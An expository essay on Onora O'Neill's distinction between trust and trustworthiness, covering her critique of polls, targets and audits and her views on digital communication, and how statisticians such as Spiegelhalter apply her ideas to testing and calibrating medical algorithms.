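# Onora O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness, and the use of her distinction for technology

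## What O'Neill means by trust and trustworthiness

Onora O'Neill is a British moral and political philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. She was Principal of Newnham College, Cambridge, from 1992 to 2006, and became a life peer in 1999, sitting in the House of Lords as a crossbencher (a member without a party). In 2002 she gave the Reith Lectures, a prestigious BBC series, on trust. Her main claim is that public debate focuses too much on how much people trust others and too little on whether those others deserve it. Statisticians, a British regulator and writers on artificial intelligence have since used this distinction between trust and trustworthiness, though O'Neill wrote little about AI.

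O'Neill gives no formal definition of trust. *O'Neill 1*, a University of Cambridge summary of her public influence, notes that she asks when we should find people trustworthy, not what trust is. But she uses the two words consistently enough to show what she means by them. Trust is an attitude or decision of the person who trusts, who depends on someone in some matter without a guarantee. Trustworthiness is a property of the other party, who must be competent, honest and reliable in that matter. Either can occur without the other. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from the Reith Lectures, recalls the shepherd boy who cried wolf. His false alarms fooled people repeatedly, so for a while they trusted him though he didn't deserve it. Cassandra, the prophetess of Troy, told the truth and nobody believed her.

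Many philosophers also separate trust from reliance, which means depending on a person or thing to perform without expecting goodwill or commitment. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, follows Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper drew moral philosophers to the subject, in noting that a blackmailer relies on his victim to pay but does not trust him. O'Neill draws this distinction less strictly, which matters when she infers trust from what people do.

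### From missing guarantees to well-placed trust

O'Neill begins by arguing that no amount of checking can guarantee how other people will act. Auditors go over accounts, examiners mark papers and the police investigate crimes, but someone must then decide whether the people doing the checking deserve trust. If checking could prove how someone will act, there would be no need to trust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also ties trust to risk in this way, and O'Neill's critics do not usually dispute this first step.

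Trust will therefore sometimes go to the wrong people, including con artists and embezzlers, who make a living from it. This makes the amount of trust a bad thing to aim at. O'Neill's stock example is Bernard Madoff, the American financier who took billions of dollars from hundreds of people and got away with it for almost two decades. She recounts the case in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing she wrote with Bardrick, a banker from Citi. Madoff's investors had plenty of trust, but they placed it in the wrong person. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a short public talk from 2013, O'Neill calls "more trust" a stupid aim. She would rather have more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy.

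Misplaced mistrust can also do harm. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture from March 2009, O'Neill discusses, alongside Madoff, parents who refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). They thought the injection was riskier than the disease, and exposed their own and other people's children to measles. According to Thomas's review, *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, O'Neill had already argued in a 2002 book on medical ethics that misplaced mistrust can do as much damage as misplaced trust, and that nobody can live without trusting at all. Suspecting everyone is therefore no safer than trusting everyone. The sensible aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting people only in the matters where they are trustworthy.

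In the 2013 talk, O'Neill objects to politicians and executives speaking of rebuilding trust. Trust is something other people give, she argues, so nobody can rebuild it on their behalf. An institution with a bad reputation can become trustworthy and give people usable evidence that it is, but they may still not trust it. Thomas reports her view that the drive for openness in British public life had made the people in public life more trustworthy without making the public trust them more.

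### Competence, honesty and reliability

Competence is the ability to do the task. O'Neill mentions friends who, she has noticed, overestimate their ability to do certain things. They may be honest and turn up every time, but work beyond their abilities will still go badly. In the Reith Lectures, she says that people who sincerely take on such work are not deceivers.

Honesty concerns whether people say what they believe and mean what they promise. An embezzler who understands the accounts and never misses a deadline is competent and reliable but not honest. O'Neill spends more time on honesty than on either of the other two conditions in the Reith Lectures, where she calls deception "the real enemy of trust". Deceivers mislead on purpose, and they excuse themselves from obligations that they count on everyone else to meet. In 2013 she joked that if she had friends who were competent, reliable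 and extremely dishonest, she had not spotted it yet. As she observed in the 2009 lecture, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to get anywhere. This probably makes honesty the hardest of the three conditions to check.

O'Neill illustrates reliability with a friend who is competent and honest but whom she would not ask to post a letter, because the friend forgets things. O'Neill and Bardrick define the condition as reliability *in* honesty and competence, which means staying honest and competent over time. On a strict reading, a dishonest person therefore cannot be reliable, though in the 2013 talk O'Neill evidently means reliability in the everyday sense of doing something every time. The stricter sense seems more useful for institutions, since one honest set of accounts gives little assurance about next year's.

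In the 2017 briefing, O'Neill says that these three standards are indispensable but that others matter too. In 2013 she said that someone who meets all three gives us a pretty good reason to trust them.

O'Neill took some years to settle on the list of honesty, competence and reliability. The Reith excerpts discuss deception at length and briefly mention reliable sources and reporters who write on things beyond their competence, but they don't combine these into a list. In the March 2009 lecture she names four things to judge: honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Two months later, a University of Cambridge notice for another of her lectures quotes her on reliability, competence and motivation, without honesty. The earliest dated text with exactly the three appears to be the abstract of O'Neill's *Perverting Trust* (2011), a lecture she gave that November. Cambridge's summary of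 her influence quotes her on all three and attributes the quotation to the 2002 lectures, but the reference is incomplete and the wording is close to the 2011 abstract, so the earlier date looks doubtful. The list reached a large audience through O'Neill's TED talk *What we don't understand about trust* (2013), for which TED counts almost 1.9 million views.

O'Neill does not explain in these texts why she dropped motivation from her account. Without it, a bank that keeps its word only because it fears the regulator can still count as trustworthy. Those who think, as Baier did, that trust involves expecting goodwill would say that the bank's customers merely rely on it. The same disagreement underlies the question of whether anyone can trust a machine at all.

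All three conditions apply to particular matters. In the Reith Lectures O'Neill says that she might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, her family doctor to deal with a sore throat but not a heart attack, and her bank with her current account but not her life savings. The doctor example is clearly about competence. The bank example is less clear, because the task is almost the same (keep the money and give it back) but the possible loss is much larger. A "matter" therefore has to include what is at stake as well as what is to be done, though O'Neill does not say so explicitly. In 2013 she gave a similar example of a schoolteacher who could be trusted to teach a class of small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She adds that "To do what?" is a sensible answer to the question "do you trust fishmongers?"

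In her 2009 lecture, O'Neill narrows the judgement further. She says we usually need to judge one claim or one commitment, such as whether a man's account of how his car was damaged is true, or whether the other driver will keep a promise to pay for it. This makes the task easier, because we don't have to settle whether the other driver is trustworthy in general, which she thinks a few examples of good or bad conduct could never show.

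### The supposed crisis of trust

Pollsters ask a much cruder question, which is whether people trust a whole profession. In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill reported a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90 per cent of respondents in Britain generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent trusted journalists. A respondent may have known one careful doctor and one careless one, and may trust the careful one only about some complaints, but has to combine these views into a single answer before the pollster averages the responses. O'Neill therefore distinguishes judgements, which separate one case from another and can be shown by evidence to be poor, from attitudes to a whole group, which can be entirely independent of evidence. The poll does not show whether doctors or journalists deserve the level of trust it reports.

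In the abstract of *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill says such polls are for political parties, advertisers and campaigners, who want to influence attitudes and so need to know what they are. Someone deciding where to place trust learns little from them, because other people's trust may be misplaced. As she told her audience in 2009, fifty thousand people who buy the same biscuits can all be wrong. She later allowed an exception in a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), where she accepts that consumer rankings can help if the respondents are a representative sample and the product is standardised. This is presumably because everybody is then answering about the same thing.

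She also doubts the claim, drawn from polls, that trust has declined, though her account of the figures has changed. In 2002 she accepted good evidence that people *say* they trust less, but compared the press's repetition of this to an echo, which doesn't confirm the words it repeats. In 2009 she said that polls in Britain and elsewhere generally showed trust falling, and used this as evidence against the targets and audits of the period. By 2013 she saw little sign of a fall, since journalists and politicians were still at the bottom, as they had been twenty years earlier, and judges and nurses were still near the top. Ipsos' *Trust* (2019) gives this later view some support for Britain, where trust in other people had changed little over twenty years. In the United States it had fallen steadily since the early 1970s, when already only a minority thought that most people could be trusted.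 However, trust in other people is a different question from trust in professions. O'Neill's main objection holds whether or not the figures show a fall, because it concerns what such answers can show. Her use of falling trust as evidence against audit is less secure, because it relies on the polls as a measure of trust.

The belief that trust is declining has persisted despite O'Neill's criticism of it. A comment piece in The National (2026) even credits her Reith Lectures with predicting a loss of trust in institutions. But in the lectures she doubted that people trusted less, and thought the supposed crisis was mostly "a culture of suspicion".

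O'Neill thinks that what people do is better evidence of trust than what they tell pollsters. Nearly everyone in Britain drinks tap water, eats food from supermarkets and shares the road with bad drivers. People who say they do not trust the police call them when trouble comes, and people who say they do not trust hospital consultants are cross when their operations are late. Some might object that these people have no alternative, but O'Neill replies that they often do. Anyone who seriously mistrusted tap water could boil it or buy bottled water, and people do so where supplies really are doubtful. Avoiding a product takes more money or trouble than saying you mistrust it. But nobody can opt out of public goods, so conduct there is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust, and only what people say is left. Since what people say proves unreliable when it can be checked against their conduct,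 O'Neill sees no reason to rely on it when it cannot.

This is a strong argument against taking polls at face value, but a weaker argument that people still trust. Having a choice is a matter of degree, and a family that doubts its tap water may drink it because it can't afford bottled water. Baier's distinction between trust and reliance also weakens the argument. A patient with serious doubts about a surgeon may still book an operation because the illness frightens them more, and so rely on the surgeon with very little trust. O'Neill does show that the suspicion people profess seldom governs how they live. Her argument leaves open how much of their conduct amounts to trust and whether that trust is well placed.

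Social scientists have a different challenge for O'Neill, because answers to some crude survey questions correlate with things that matter. For decades researchers have asked people in many countries whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. The question deliberately leaves out who is to be trusted and to do what. In the results Simpson collects, people who give the trusting answer report better health and live longer, and societies with many of them have stronger growth and less corruption. He concludes that a high-trust society is much better to live in. This is not necessarily a case for more trust, because people in such places may give the trusting answer because those around them mostly keep their word. In that case trustworthiness would explain the benefits, and a correlation by itself cannot distinguish the two explanations. Two of the studies Simpson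 cites lean towards O'Neill's view. One found that too much trust lowers a person's income, and the other found that trusting people are better at detecting lies, so they are hardly just gullible. Still, the findings suggest that she is too dismissive of general questions, since the answers carry some information about a society even if they cannot help anyone choose a bank.

### Trust that goes beyond the evidence

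For O'Neill, one judges how trustworthy someone is and trusts or refuses trust in response. Other philosophers doubt that trust always works like this. Simpson distinguishes trust that follows the evidence from trust that goes beyond it. One example is a friend who protests that she has been unjustly accused, despite strong evidence against her. Many people feel that they ought to believe her, and that weighing her word as they would a stranger's would already be a failure of friendship. On this view, trusting someone shows respect for them and helps make the relationship what it is, so the value of trust does not depend only on whether they do what they are trusted to do.

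Trust can also prompt its recipient to deserve it. A shopkeeper might give the keys to an employee with a conviction for theft, hoping that being trusted will keep him honest. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It could work because, as Simpson notes, a person who accepts someone's trust may see it as a reason to be trustworthy. If that is right, O'Neill's order is sometimes reversed, because the evidence that the employee is trustworthy would appear only after the shopkeeper had trusted him.

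O'Neill does not discuss these cases in her lectures, but we can put together much of a reply from what she says there. She never asks for proof in advance, since her argument starts from the lack of it. In the Reith Lectures, she says that a few questions and a short meeting are enough for us to begin placing some trust, which we then extend or reduce as we see how the other person performs. Her account therefore allows the shopkeeper to hand over the key to the door some months before the key to the safe. She also says that close relatives trust one another without full disclosure, and that she may trust her friends wholeheartedly without wanting to know everything about their private lives. She rejects blind trust, of the kind that small children give. In the case of the accused friend, years of talking to her and seeing whether her word is reliable provide a kind of evidence that the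 police do not have, so a person who believes her on that basis has not gone beyond the evidence.

This does not settle cases where the friend's own history also counts against her. O'Neill's account may then give a reason to stand by her, but none to believe her, and someone who values loyalty will find that too little. Simpson takes such dilemmas seriously but still argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. O'Neill is also mainly concerned with strangers and institutions, where the objection is much weaker. A patient has no friendship with a drug company to honour, and the patient's faith in the company's drug does not make it safer. Trust in experts is largely what Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, call epistemic trust, which applies to what people believe and the reasons they give. Although being trusted may lead a thief to reform, the public's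 trust does not make an expert's wrong estimate correct.

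## The evidence people need in order to judge

If trust should follow the evidence, people need evidence they can use. In daily life they mostly have it, because they deal with the same people, such as a local newsagent, often enough to learn what to expect. In her 2009 lecture on audit, O'Neill says we can't judge institutions this way, because we don't know the people in them, can't see what they do, and often can't follow their expertise. Societies therefore create indirect evidence through professional codes, declarations of interest, targets, inspections and audits, which produce information about how well somebody else is doing a job.

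Managers and boards use this information to keep standards up, and the public uses it to decide whom to trust. O'Neill thinks some systems of accountability fail managers, some fail the public, and some fail both.

### Targets and league tables

By 2002 British governments had spent about two decades tightening their control of schools, hospitals, universities and police forces, increasingly through targets and published league tables. O'Neill makes her main case against this in the Reith excerpts that Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative republished. Each profession has its own aim, such as teaching pupils or caring for patients, which is hard to measure. Officials therefore pick something easy to count, such as exam passes or the length of a waiting list, and attach money and reputation to it. Even the people who devise these indicators know they are substitutes. But once a school's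 ranking depends on exam passes, it has a reason to raise the number of passes whether or not its pupils learn more.

In O'Neill's school example, several boards set A levels, the exams that pupils in England take at about 18. If one board offers an easier exam in a subject, schools have reason to choose it even if the course is worse. Hospitals face a similar temptation, because they can shorten a waiting list faster by concentrating on certain procedures. If a surgical team can do six cataract operations in the time that one difficult hip replacement takes, a waiting-list target favours the cataracts, even if the hip patient is in much more pain. The schools and hospitals can make these choices without lying or breaking a rule. O'Neill adds that the public then blames professionals for responding to the incentives that government gave them.

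The same figures are also poor evidence for the public. Anyone who ranks schools by their average number of good passes assumes that a pass in one subject is worth as much as a pass in another. As O'Neill says, that assumption goes well beyond the evidence. Parents see the ranking but not the assumption. If a school moves up the table, they can't tell whether it has improved its teaching or changed its exam board.

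O'Neill gives reasons to expect this conduct, but she doesn't count the schools or hospitals that engaged in it. For schools, she refers her 2009 audience to Warwick Mansell's book *Education by Numbers*. She says research into which kinds of accountability produce trustworthy conduct would be far more useful than surveys of trust, and far harder to do.

She wants to keep accountability, but in a form she calls intelligent accountability. An institution has some freedom to run itself, within a framework of financial and other reporting. It explains its successes and failures to people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence, and they report their independent judgement. The external examiners who check other universities' marking seem close to what she has in mind, since she regrets that they lost influence when central assessment of teaching came in. An inspector who sits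 in on lessons can notice that pupils have passed an easy exam without learning much.

This has problems that she says little about. Inspectors are expensive, parents can't easily rank ten schools from ten written reports, and members of a profession may go easy on one another. In 2009 she said only that the improvements would differ from one field to another. Reisz (2020), in *Onora O'Neill*, an interview for Times Higher Education, remarks that her view may sound like an insider's argument for trusting professionals to do the right thing. It isn't quite that, since independent judges should expose bad professionals as well as vindicate good ones, but it does depend heavily on those judges.

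### Who vouches for the auditors

O'Neill accepts that the question "who will guard the guardians?" has no complete answer, because checking has to end in trust somewhere. The people closest to an audit may not want an honest one, which is the serious point behind the joke definitions of a good auditor that opened the 2009 lecture. For a manager, a good auditor "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away". For a shareholder, a good auditor is fast and cheap and never misses a fraud, except perhaps a profitable one.

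O'Neill therefore judges an audit by whether it supports trustworthiness and shows where it is missing, not by whether it increases trust. An auditor who approves a swindler's accounts increases trust in the swindler, and people would be better off without that audit. Managers behave better if they know an auditor's reservations will have consequences for them, and investors can keep their savings out of a company that has no clean audit. O'Neill warns against separating these two purposes by giving professionals audits and everybody else public relations.

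O'Neill doesn't explain in the lecture how an outsider should judge the auditor, but her list of accountability measures suggests an answer. It includes qualifications, regulatory supervision and rules on conflicts of interest, which accountants discussed at length after the American energy company Enron collapsed. An investor who could never audit a company may still be able to find out whether its auditor has other business with it. That is easier than finding out whether the accounts are right, and although it doesn't prove that they are, we can't ask for much more if trust never comes with guarantees.

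### Why disclosure is not enough

In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill argues that if institutions published everything and let the public judge for itself, this would remove secrecy but not necessarily deception, since liars can publish too. Publicity may even make people less honest. For example, a head teacher who expects others to see a reference may write something bland and useless. In *Power and publication*, a 2013 interview in King's Review, she complained that officials thought they were doing something good by "shovelling stuff into the public domain", where hardly anyone would find it.

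O'Neill wanted "intelligent openness", a phrase she said she had managed to get into a few public documents. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) adopted it as a standard for scientific data. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group behind that report, says that data must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable (or usable, in other versions). Statisticians have since applied these four tests to algorithms. The paper also says that mass disclosure usually fails the tests, and that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding. Assessability is the most demanding test. People must be able to judge how reliable the data are and how competent their creators were (Royal Society, 2014).

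The consent form a patient signs before an operation can pass some of these tests and fail others. O'Neill discusses such forms in the audit lecture, though she doesn't apply the four tests to them. The form is accessible, since the patient is holding it, but it often isn't intelligible. She recalls television doctors shouting across an emergency room to ask whether a colleague has "consented" a patient, as if consenting were something the doctor does.

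Suppose the hospital rewrites the form in plain English, and it now states that 2 in 100 patients suffer a serious complication. The patient can understand that figure, and if the form also gives the risk of leaving her condition untreated, she can use it to compare her options. But she still can't assess the figure, because a careless hospital could give her the same form as a careful one. She doesn't know who counted the complications, whether the figure comes from this hospital or from a trial on younger people, or how many times her surgeon has done the operation.

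To make the form assessable, the hospital would have to give the source of the figure and the surgeon's record, and say who outside the hospital had checked them. The patient needn't do the statistics herself. The Royal Society's definitions, which *A decadal view of biodiversity informatics* reproduces, call for different versions for different audiences, so she could get a short sheet and her family doctor could get the data behind it. She would then be trusting her doctor, which O'Neill accepts, since she says in the Reith Lectures that informed consent presupposes trust and so can't be its basis.

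The tests can also conflict. A league table is easy to understand partly because it leaves out the assumptions a reader would need to assess it. Consent forms include too much, because they contain whatever protects the hospital from liability. O'Neill thinks patients might trust doctors much more if doctors gave them a simplified but honest account, though such an account would not meet the standards doctors have to follow.

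### Messages without a known source

Online, people often can't assess a message because they don't know who wrote it or who paid for it. This is the main theme of O'Neill's *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2022), a short book on the ethics of communication. She treats accessibility, intelligibility and assessability as conditions of any communication, including fraud. A swindler's email must reach its victim, make sense, and allow the victim to form a view of it. This is a weaker sense of "assessable" than the Royal Society's, since the victim may have no way to check the email. She complains that digital technology has made people vastly easier to reach while often making it harder for them to check what they receive.

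She doesn't think the problem is new. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates objects that written words circulate without their author, who is not there to answer questions. O'Neill's draft lecture *Communication and Democracy in a Digital Age* (2019) describes how later societies dealt with this. After printing spread, it took about two centuries to develop copyright, conventions of attribution, and clear responsibilities for authors, printers and publishers. Editors, translators and librarians also came between writer and reader, and when they did their work well, they helped readers judge what they read. Many early internet enthusiasts saw these intermediaries as gatekeepers and were glad to bypass them.

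O'Neill concedes that the gatekeepers sometimes censored or damaged public debate, and in 2002 she had complained that British newspapers had no duty to show readers their evidence. But she argues that new intermediaries have replaced the old ones. They include data analysts, influencers, the customers who pay to have messages sent to selected people and, above all, the tech companies that run the platforms. Newspaper readers could at least see who published the paper, whereas in 2019, she noted, digital content didn't need an imprint, the line that identifies whoever is responsible for it.

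Targeting makes this worse. In the Stories of Impact podcast *The Ethics of Communication with Dr. Onora O'Neill*, she describes how people spread false news in different versions, each designed to appeal to a particular audience. If a party prints one leaflet for everybody, its opponents can read it and reply, but if it sends a hundred versions to a hundred groups, a voter may never meet anyone who has seen the same claim and knows it is false. By 2020 she had changed her mind a little about the supposed crisis of trust, telling Reisz that there was probably more evidence for one than in 2002 because so much communication now passed through digital technologies and new intermediaries.

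Readers who can't check a source may look at what other people think of it. O'Neill criticised this shortcut in *Facebook's Trust Rankings Can't Be Trusted*, in September 2018, after news that Facebook was scoring its users' trustworthiness. She argues that a reputation may not match the facts, as Madoff's did not. She thinks rankings can help with standardised products, but only if the people ranking them have used them. Political claims are not standardised, and people don't test a claim by believing or liking it. Thousands of approving clicks therefore show that a message is popular but don't show whether it is true.

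This is a good argument against popularity rankings, but it may not apply to Facebook's score. O'Neill describes the score as based on how trustworthy other users consider a person. According to Fortune (2018), Facebook's product manager said that the score ran from zero to one and was one tool among several, but didn't say what went into it. If Facebook checked whether the stories a user reported as false were actually false, the score was closer to a track record, which O'Neill accepts as evidence. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it did, so the score failed the test of assessability however Facebook calculated it.

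### Limiting anonymity for the powerful

O'Neill's remedy is to limit anonymity, but whose anonymity she wants to limit has changed. In the 2013 interview she wanted to control anonymous posting in general. She was struck by cases of cyberbullying, and by a Dublin family who received scandalous emails about themselves that turned out to come from their son's twelve-year-old friend. Even then she accepted pseudonyms if someone could trace the writer, and suggested that a service provider might protect people's identities unless a discussion turned to threats or defamation.

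By 2019 O'Neill's target was narrower. In the draft lecture, she accepts that investigative journalists may need anonymity against repressive regimes or powerful corporations, and says that individuals' social media posts deserve the same protection as their other speech. She sees much less reason to protect those who organise, fund and profit from spreading these posts. *Rethinking the ethics of digital communication* (Aytac 2023), a review of her book, reports that the book also targets people "with power to control or fund digital communication", such as politicians and companies that buy advertisements aimed at small groups. She considers naming these customers the necessary first step towards reform.

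Her proposal therefore doesn't require everyone to post under their real name. The book separates users, who post and read, from customers, who pay the platform. Some people don't fit neatly into either group, such as an influencer with a million followers who has never bought an advertisement. Naming the customer also gives people only some of the evidence they need. A voter who learns that an oil company paid for a message about petrol taxes knows to examine it more closely, but still has to find out whether it is true.

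Aytac doubts that this is the right place to start. He argues that the companies that sell targeted advertising are already well known, and that the root of the trouble is their private and arbitrary control over public debate. O'Neill does consider that control. Her book's index has entries for anti-trust measures and corporate accountability, and in the podcast she says, "with great reluctance", that tech companies need regulation. But in the book's preface she sets detailed legal proposals aside, because her subject is ethics and such proposals would soon date. This explains why she doesn't pursue Aytac's solution, but not why naming customers has to come first. The two remedies also deal with different problems. Naming the buyer of an advertisement would tell voters who paid for it but leave Facebook as powerful as before, and voters still wouldn't know the buyer if Facebook were only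 broken up.

Aytac also thinks that O'Neill recognises too few good uses of anonymity. Queer people and feminists in liberal democracies may need it as protection from hostility, and employees may need it because employers sometimes punish them for their politics. Her remedy is narrow enough to avoid much of this objection, since few of these people buy targeted advertising. Aytac himself suggests limiting anonymity only as an exception, for powerful actors. His objection is stronger against her 2013 position, because an employee with a traceable pseudonym has to worry about who might trace it.

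Enforcement is another difficulty. In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, O'Neill points out that local authorities can refuse a taxi service a licence to operate in their area. They have no such power over a political message paid for abroad. In her draft lecture, she says that none of Britain's communications regulators is properly equipped to deal with speech that is anonymous or controlled from another country.

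In a review of O'Neill's *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, published under the same title, Risse agrees with her that those who shape communication should be identifiable. He also agrees that neither consent forms nor better digital literacy will be enough, since nobody has time to study all the terms they accept. He disagrees with her about rights. O'Neill argues that the human rights most relevant to speech, freedom of expression and privacy, leave out honesty, civility and respect for evidence. Freedom of expression protects speakers but does little for an audience that can't assess what they say. Risse replies that once people talk more about duties and responsibility, much of her criticism of rights has been met. Their disagreement seems small, because O'Neill calls both rights important and objects only to treating them as sufficient. She would probably still insist that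 some duties, such as truthfulness, don't correspond to a right that any particular person can claim.

Risse also regrets that the book omits deepfakes, fabricated recordings that may soon make video useless for settling disputes about what happened. When the podcast's interviewer raised them, O'Neill agreed that they were troubling but moved on to online harms in general. But her emphasis on sources suggests that if viewers can no longer tell from a video whether it is genuine, they have to rely more on knowing who made it and who is vouching for it.

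O'Neill says very little about artificial intelligence itself. In July 2019 she lectured for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI, but her subject in *Norms for Communication and Digital Technologies* (O'Neill, 2019) was the ethics of communication. The index to her book lists artificial intelligence only on page 9, which also mentions machine learning, algorithms and autonomous vehicles.

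## Judging algorithms by their trustworthiness

Statisticians did more than O'Neill to apply her distinction to algorithms. The most prominent is David Spiegelhalter of Cambridge, a former president of the Royal Statistical Society. In a guest blog for Britain's statistics regulator, he admits to an "obsession" with her ideas, above all that authorities should demonstrate trustworthiness instead of trying to make people trust them.

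In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a conference talk to machine-learning researchers, Spiegelhalter (2018) separated claims *about* an algorithm from claims *by* it. A developer who says that a program diagnoses ulcers as well as a doctor makes a claim about it. The program itself makes a claim when it gives a particular patient a 68 per cent chance of an ulcer. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program mainly needs to check the developer's claim, while the patient needs to know whether to believe the 68 per cent. The developer's claim can be true even if the patient's figure is wrong, because a program that usually picks the right disease may still give probabilities that are far too high.

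### Four stages of testing

Spiegelhalter proposes testing claims about an algorithm in four stages, modelled on the phases of drug trials. He set them out again in the article *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020).

Developers start by running the algorithm on cases they did not use to build it. Spiegelhalter demonstrates this with records of 1,309 passengers on the Titanic, using 70 per cent of them to build several algorithms and the rest to test them. A simple decision tree correctly predicted whether passengers survived in 81 per cent of the test cases, and a neural network in 79 per cent. Predicting that every passenger died would have been correct in 64 per cent. He then redrew the test sample thousands of times to see how stable the ranking was. He put the probability that the tree was really the best at 63 per cent, so a developer who simply announced that it was the best would be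 claiming too much.

Test cases show how often an algorithm is right, but finding out whether people do any better takes a comparison with humans. When experts assessed Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, they found more than 30 per cent of its judgements unacceptable, but they thought the same of the clinicians' judgements. Such comparisons can also make a program look better than it is. In 2018 the company Babylon published studies of its diagnostic system, and critics in the Lancet objected to the selected cases, the influence on the results of one doctor who performed poorly, and the lack of statistical tests.

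A program that does well in the laboratory may not help patients, because busy doctors may ignore it or follow it when it is wrong. Only a controlled trial in real use can measure its effect. Researchers can't always randomise patients one by one, since a doctor who has used the program for one patient may treat the next patient differently even without it. They can instead randomise doctors or whole teams, or introduce the program at different sites in a random order.

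A good trial result can go out of date, so somebody has to keep monitoring the algorithm. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for diagnosing abdominal pain whose accuracy at a Scottish centre fell from 78 to 55 per cent over 15 years. At first it was more accurate than all the clinicians, but by the end it was below the average for resident doctors. Harder cases may explain part of the fall, because one of the original researchers recalls that doctors gradually stopped using the program for obvious ones.

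The comparison with drugs is weakest when an algorithm ages. A tablet stays the same after its trial, but developers usually fix an ageing algorithm by updating it, and the updated version is partly a new product that nobody has tested in a trial.

### How a weak program helped patients

Spiegelhalter's main example of a controlled trial tested the same abdominal-pain program, developed at the University of Leeds from the early 1970s. The program used naive Bayes, a simple method that starts from how common each disease is and adjusts the odds for each symptom, treating the symptoms as independent of one another.

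The trial lasted 29 months and covered more than 5,000 patients. It randomly divided 40 junior doctors in accident and emergency into four groups. Twelve worked as usual. Another 12 filled in a structured form for each patient and had to give an initial diagnosis. Eight had the form and the computer, and the last eight also received feedback on their performance.

The program was right only 64 per cent of the time, and less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis. Doctors found it clumsy, used it in about half of cases and often got the result too late. The program very rarely corrected a wrong initial diagnosis. Yet admissions and surgery fell by more than 45 per cent among patients with non-specific abdominal pain, which is pain that doctors can't trace to a particular disease.

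Spiegelhalter's explanation is that the forms and the computer changed how junior doctors worked. The doctors had to commit to a diagnosis, and they correctly recognised non-specific pain more often. They therefore admitted fewer patients with such pain, and fewer of these patients had an operation they didn't need.

A larger study, co-authored by Spiegelhalter, tried to measure how much each part of the package contributed. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered 16,737 patients in eight hospitals. With forms alone, the accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent, and with forms and computers it reached 64.8 per cent. In the study's statistical analysis, forms and computers contributed about equally to the improvement. Wong and colleagues, looking back, give more weight to disciplined data collection than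 to the computer's advice. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, argued that the studies were badly designed, that the computer was less accurate than clinicians, and that future work should concentrate on forms and feedback. These views are easier to reconcile if the computer helped mainly by giving doctors a reason to take the form seriously, though the studies don't prove that.

Admissions fell, but Adams and colleagues found no sign that doctors were sending home people who needed surgery. Among patients with appendicitis, the proportion whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent. Because this compares the hospitals before and after they got the system, other changes may have contributed.

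O'Neill's question "To do what?" is useful here because the program didn't deserve much trust as a diagnostician, but there was good reason to trust the whole package to reduce unnecessary admissions and surgery. A hospital that only compared results with and without the computer might have credited the machine with benefits that a paper form could partly have provided.

### Checking the probabilities

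The patient still needs to know whether to believe the figure the computer gives her. Spiegelhalter's talk includes a program called GLADYS, which interviewed patients with stomach pain and showed its reasoning as points for and against an ulcer. Every patient started at −8 points because about 30 per cent of them had an ulcer. In his example, the patient's answers add 28 points (including 4 for smoking and 3 for waking at night) and subtract 12, leaving 8, which the program converts into a 68 per cent chance of an ulcer. A doctor can see which answers mattered and notice if one of them is wrong. But the 68 per cent could be wrong even if the sum is clear.

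We can check that by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. Of every 100 patients the program gives a 68 per cent chance of having an ulcer, about 68 should have one.

Suppose 200 patients come to a clinic, 100 of whom have ulcers, and three programs assess them. Two programs sort the patients identically into a likely group of 100, of whom 80 have ulcers, and an unlikely group of 100, of whom 20 do. These two differ only in the probabilities they assign to each group. The third gives every patient the same probability.

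| Program | Stated chance of an ulcer | Correct diagnoses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% or 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% or 5% | 80% | 0.18 |
| Same figure for all | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Spiegelhalter uses the Brier score to compare algorithms. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an ulcer as 1 and no ulcer as 0. A lower score is better. In the calibrated program's likely group, 80 patients have a gap of 0.2 and 20 have a gap of 0.8, so the score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. The unlikely group has the same score.

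The calibrated and overconfident programs make the same number of correct diagnoses, so a developer could truthfully advertise 80 per cent accuracy for either. But a patient who hears 95 per cent may accept a treatment she would have refused at 80 per cent. Checking calibration distinguishes the two programs, but it isn't enough by itself, because the program that gives everyone 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone.

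A single patient can't carry out this test. If the program gives her an 80 per cent chance of having an ulcer and she doesn't have one, that doesn't prove the program wrong, since one in five patients given that figure should have no ulcer. Somebody has to keep a record of many cases and let others check it. Even then, a figure can be right overall but wrong for particular groups. If 50 younger and 50 older patients are all given an 80 per cent chance, and 45 of the younger and 35 of the older have ulcers, the figure is right for the 100 patients together, but the actual rate is 90 per cent among the younger patients and 70 per cent among the older ones.

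Hand (2021), in *Trustworthiness of statistical inference*, connects tests like this with O'Neill's 2013 remark that making yourself vulnerable to the other party is very good evidence that you are trustworthy. Hand, a statistician, argues that the same applies to methods. A trustworthy method is one that would probably have exposed a claim as false if it were false. On this view, a program that states probabilities, rather than saying only that a patient "may" have an ulcer, is vulnerable in a useful way because its record can show that the probabilities are wrong.

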